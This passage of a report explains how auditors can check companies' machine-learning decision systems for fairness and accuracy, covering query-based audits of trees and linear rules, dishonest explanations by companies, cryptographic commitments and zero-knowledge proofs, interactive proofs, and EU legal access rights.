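For a decision tree, the explanation is the path of tests that led to the decision. The auditor changes a value on the path to reach another branch, and continues until the feature appears or no branches remain. In the worst case, the number of queries is proportional to the number of nodes in the tree. Averages over 1,000 runs were much lower:

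| Data and audited feature | Nodes | Nodes testing the feature | Queries with paths | Queries at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income, gender | 1,158 | 31 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit default, sex | 1,030 | 20 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover, wilderness area | 4,196 | 57 | 2 | 9 |

All these trees used the feature. To show that a tree never uses it, the auditor has to explore every branch. The method can also give a false positive, because a tree may test the feature and then reach the same decision either way.

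Anchors, a third kind of explanation, describe a region around an applicant in which everyone gets the same decision. In the worst case, they don't reduce the number of queries needed, but on the income data, typical anchors more than halved the number needed to learn a linear rule.

All these reductions in queries depend on honest explanations. If both the answers and the explanations come from a substitute model, the auditor can't detect the substitution from them alone. Le Merrer's *Antagonistic audits of AIs* describes a subtler trick, in which the company uses a forbidden feature to make a decision, then invents a legitimate model that gives the same decision and explains that model instead.

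If the company reports its decisions truthfully but gives false explanations, the auditor can test the explanations. For example, a linear rule recovered from a counterfactual should correctly predict the decisions on random applicants. Anchors are less useful against a dishonest company, because checking one to within Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² queries, while random pairs find a sensitivity of size Δ with about 1/Δ. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend random pairs when the company is likely to lie.

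### Binding the company to one model

A company can use a cryptographic commitment to bind itself to one model without showing the model to anyone. It publishes a code computed from the model's weights and a random number. The code reveals nothing about the weights, and the company can't feasibly find other weights that produce the same code. The company can then give the auditor a zero-knowledge proof that a statement about the committed model is true, for example that the model refuses a particular applicant. The proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of that statement.

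A commitment removes the problem of capacity, because the company can no longer switch to another model that fits the recorded answers. An ordinary random audit is then enough. But every later decision about a customer must come with a proof that the committed model made it. Otherwise the company could commit to one model and use another.

The order of the steps matters. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, examined nine certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable to a company that knows the audit data before it finalises its model. Such a company can obtain a valid certificate for a model that behaves quite differently on other data. They propose this order instead:

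1. The company commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws fresh random data and sends them to the company.
3. The company proves that the committed model meets the requirement on these data.

To certify an error rate, the auditor might draw 10,000 cases and pass the model if its observed error is at most 2 percentage points above the limit. The chance that a model within the limit fails is then below 0.1%, and so is the chance that a model more than 4 points above the limit passes. With 40,000 cases, both chances stay below 0.1% when the 2- and 4-point margins are cut to 1 and 2 points.

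### How large a model the proofs can handle

Early systems worked only for small models. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023), a survey, describes Confidential-PROFITT, which proves that a decision tree is a valid and fair result of training on a hidden data set. *FairProof* (2024) issues fairness certificates for small neural networks. More recent systems handle millions of weights:

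| System | What the company proves | Size of model | Time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential-PROFITT | the tree is fair on its training data | one decision tree | under 2 minutes |
| FairProof | similar people get the same decision | 130 weights | several minutes |
| FairZK | a limit on the gap | 47 million weights | 343 seconds |
| PANDA | small changes to one input don't change the answer | 2.9 million weights | 5 minutes |
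| zkLLM | the model gave this answer | 13 billion weights | 15 minutes |

The figures for FairProof and zkLLM come from *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025). At zkLLM's speed, generating proofs for the 2,952 answers of a standard audit would take 31 days of computing, and attaching a proof to every chatbot reply would be impractical.

FairZK computes an upper limit on the gap from the model's weights and a few population statistics, such as the difference between the groups' average incomes. It doesn't prove individual answers, so the company has no list of test applicants to prepare for. However, the limit may be uselessly high even for a fair model, so a high limit doesn't prove that the model is unfair.

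*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum et al., 2026) presents PANDA, a method for proving that small changes to a single input leave the model's decision unchanged. An auditor could ask for such proofs for 299 random applicants. If the company delivers all of them, the auditor can be 95% confident that small changes leave the decision unchanged for at least 99% of the population. Producing the proofs would take the company about 25 hours at 5 minutes each, and checking them would take the auditor about 50 minutes at 10 seconds each.

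Confidential-PROFITT covers training, but the company chooses the training data, and Luck and colleagues count the scheme among the vulnerable ones. Such proofs are difficult to extend to the training of large models. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), proving how a model was trained is much harder than proving how it produced a single answer, because training is long, often randomised and far more complex.

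### When checking is cheaper than learning

Some claims compare the company's model with other models. Suppose a lender's rule is wrong about 15% of borrowers, and the lender claims that no rule of the same type does better. The auditor can estimate the error rate from a random sample. Checking the comparison is harder, because it seems to require finding the best rule of that type.

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, study how an untrusted company can help an auditor. If some rule in the class is almost perfect, the company only needs to propose a rule for the auditor to test. Testing it takes on the order of 1/ε² labelled cases, regardless of the VC dimension d, while learning a good rule takes at least on the order of d/ε.

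If no rule is close to perfect, the company can supply evidence that every rule has a high error rate. For example, a lender that approves everyone above a cut-off score could show the auditor that 10% of the population are good borrowers who score below 0.4, and another 10% are bad borrowers who score above 0.5. With a cut-off above 0.5, the lender refuses all the good borrowers in the first group, and with any lower cut-off it approves all the bad ones in the second. Every cut-off therefore has an error rate of at least 10%, and the auditor only has to check the sizes of the two groups.

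Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to rules with d separate cut-offs, one for each part of the population. The auditor can check all d pairs of sets at once using about √d labelled cases, whereas learning the rule takes on the order of d, so both numbers grow with the model's capacity. With 10,000 cut-offs, checking takes roughly 100 cases instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The guarantee is looser than the lender's claim because it only limits the rule's error to at most about twice the best possible. For some other classes of rules, checking takes about as many cases as learning, even with the company's help.

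Two rival informants can help an auditor more than one can. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) consider an auditor who has to choose the better of two models with the help of two informants, at least one of them honest. Both informants report the models' answers and the correct answers for the same random cases. If their reports differ, the auditor uses its only query to check one disputed value, finds out which informant lied and relies on the other from then on.

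The auditor makes one query, and the two parties do the remaining work. If the auditor wants to identify the better model even when both have tiny error rates, the parties may need a number of queries that grows exponentially with the length of the input. A lender and a campaign group might be the two parties, provided that the group could also query the models and the auditor got a true answer to its query.

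### What the law lets auditors demand

EU law gives some authorities and researchers access to more than a model's answers. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, market surveillance authorities can obtain the documentation of high-risk systems, which include credit scoring systems, and the data used to train and test them. They can also demand the source code if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. Under Article 92, the Commission can also get access to the source code of general-purpose models. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to give vetted researchers data for studying systemic risks.

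Campaign groups can't use the AI Act's powers. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note in their work on two-source audits that regulation doesn't currently support zero-knowledge proofs. They also argue that the law should guarantee auditors access to the interfaces the public uses, because the company controls any interface it builds for audits.

### The dispute over query-only audits

Le Merrer and Tredan (2026), in *Fade to grey*, argue that auditors should treat the company as an opponent, because its aim of maximising profit often conflicts with the auditor's aim of measuring accurately. They accept that queries alone can't give strong guarantees against such an opponent when the model has high capacity, but warn that every additional assumption gives the company something else to falsify. Auditors should therefore assume as little as possible about the model, and only what someone can enforce,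 for example through a legal right to inspect data on the company's servers.

They also defend query-only audits against the view of Casper and colleagues that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. The same queries work on any model, whereas an audit that uses a model's internals has to be adapted to each one. Companies change their systems so often that adapting the audit could take as much effort as the queries it saves. A query-only audit also doesn't rely on what the company chooses to disclose.

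Companies have reasons to prefer answering queries to sharing model weights. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a hospital whose model weights might reveal protected information about patients. But queries can also reveal a model. For example, an auditor can recover a linear rule using binary searches or counterfactual explanations.

Some assumptions need less enforcement than others. An auditor can test a declared linear rule with random queries, but can't tell from past answers whether the company will keep using it. The auditor needs a commitment, an inspection or a continuing supply of real decisions for that. An auditor who can pose as an ordinary customer, as Privacy International did with its test CVs, needs to trust the company less, because the company can't easily tell which applications belong to the audit.
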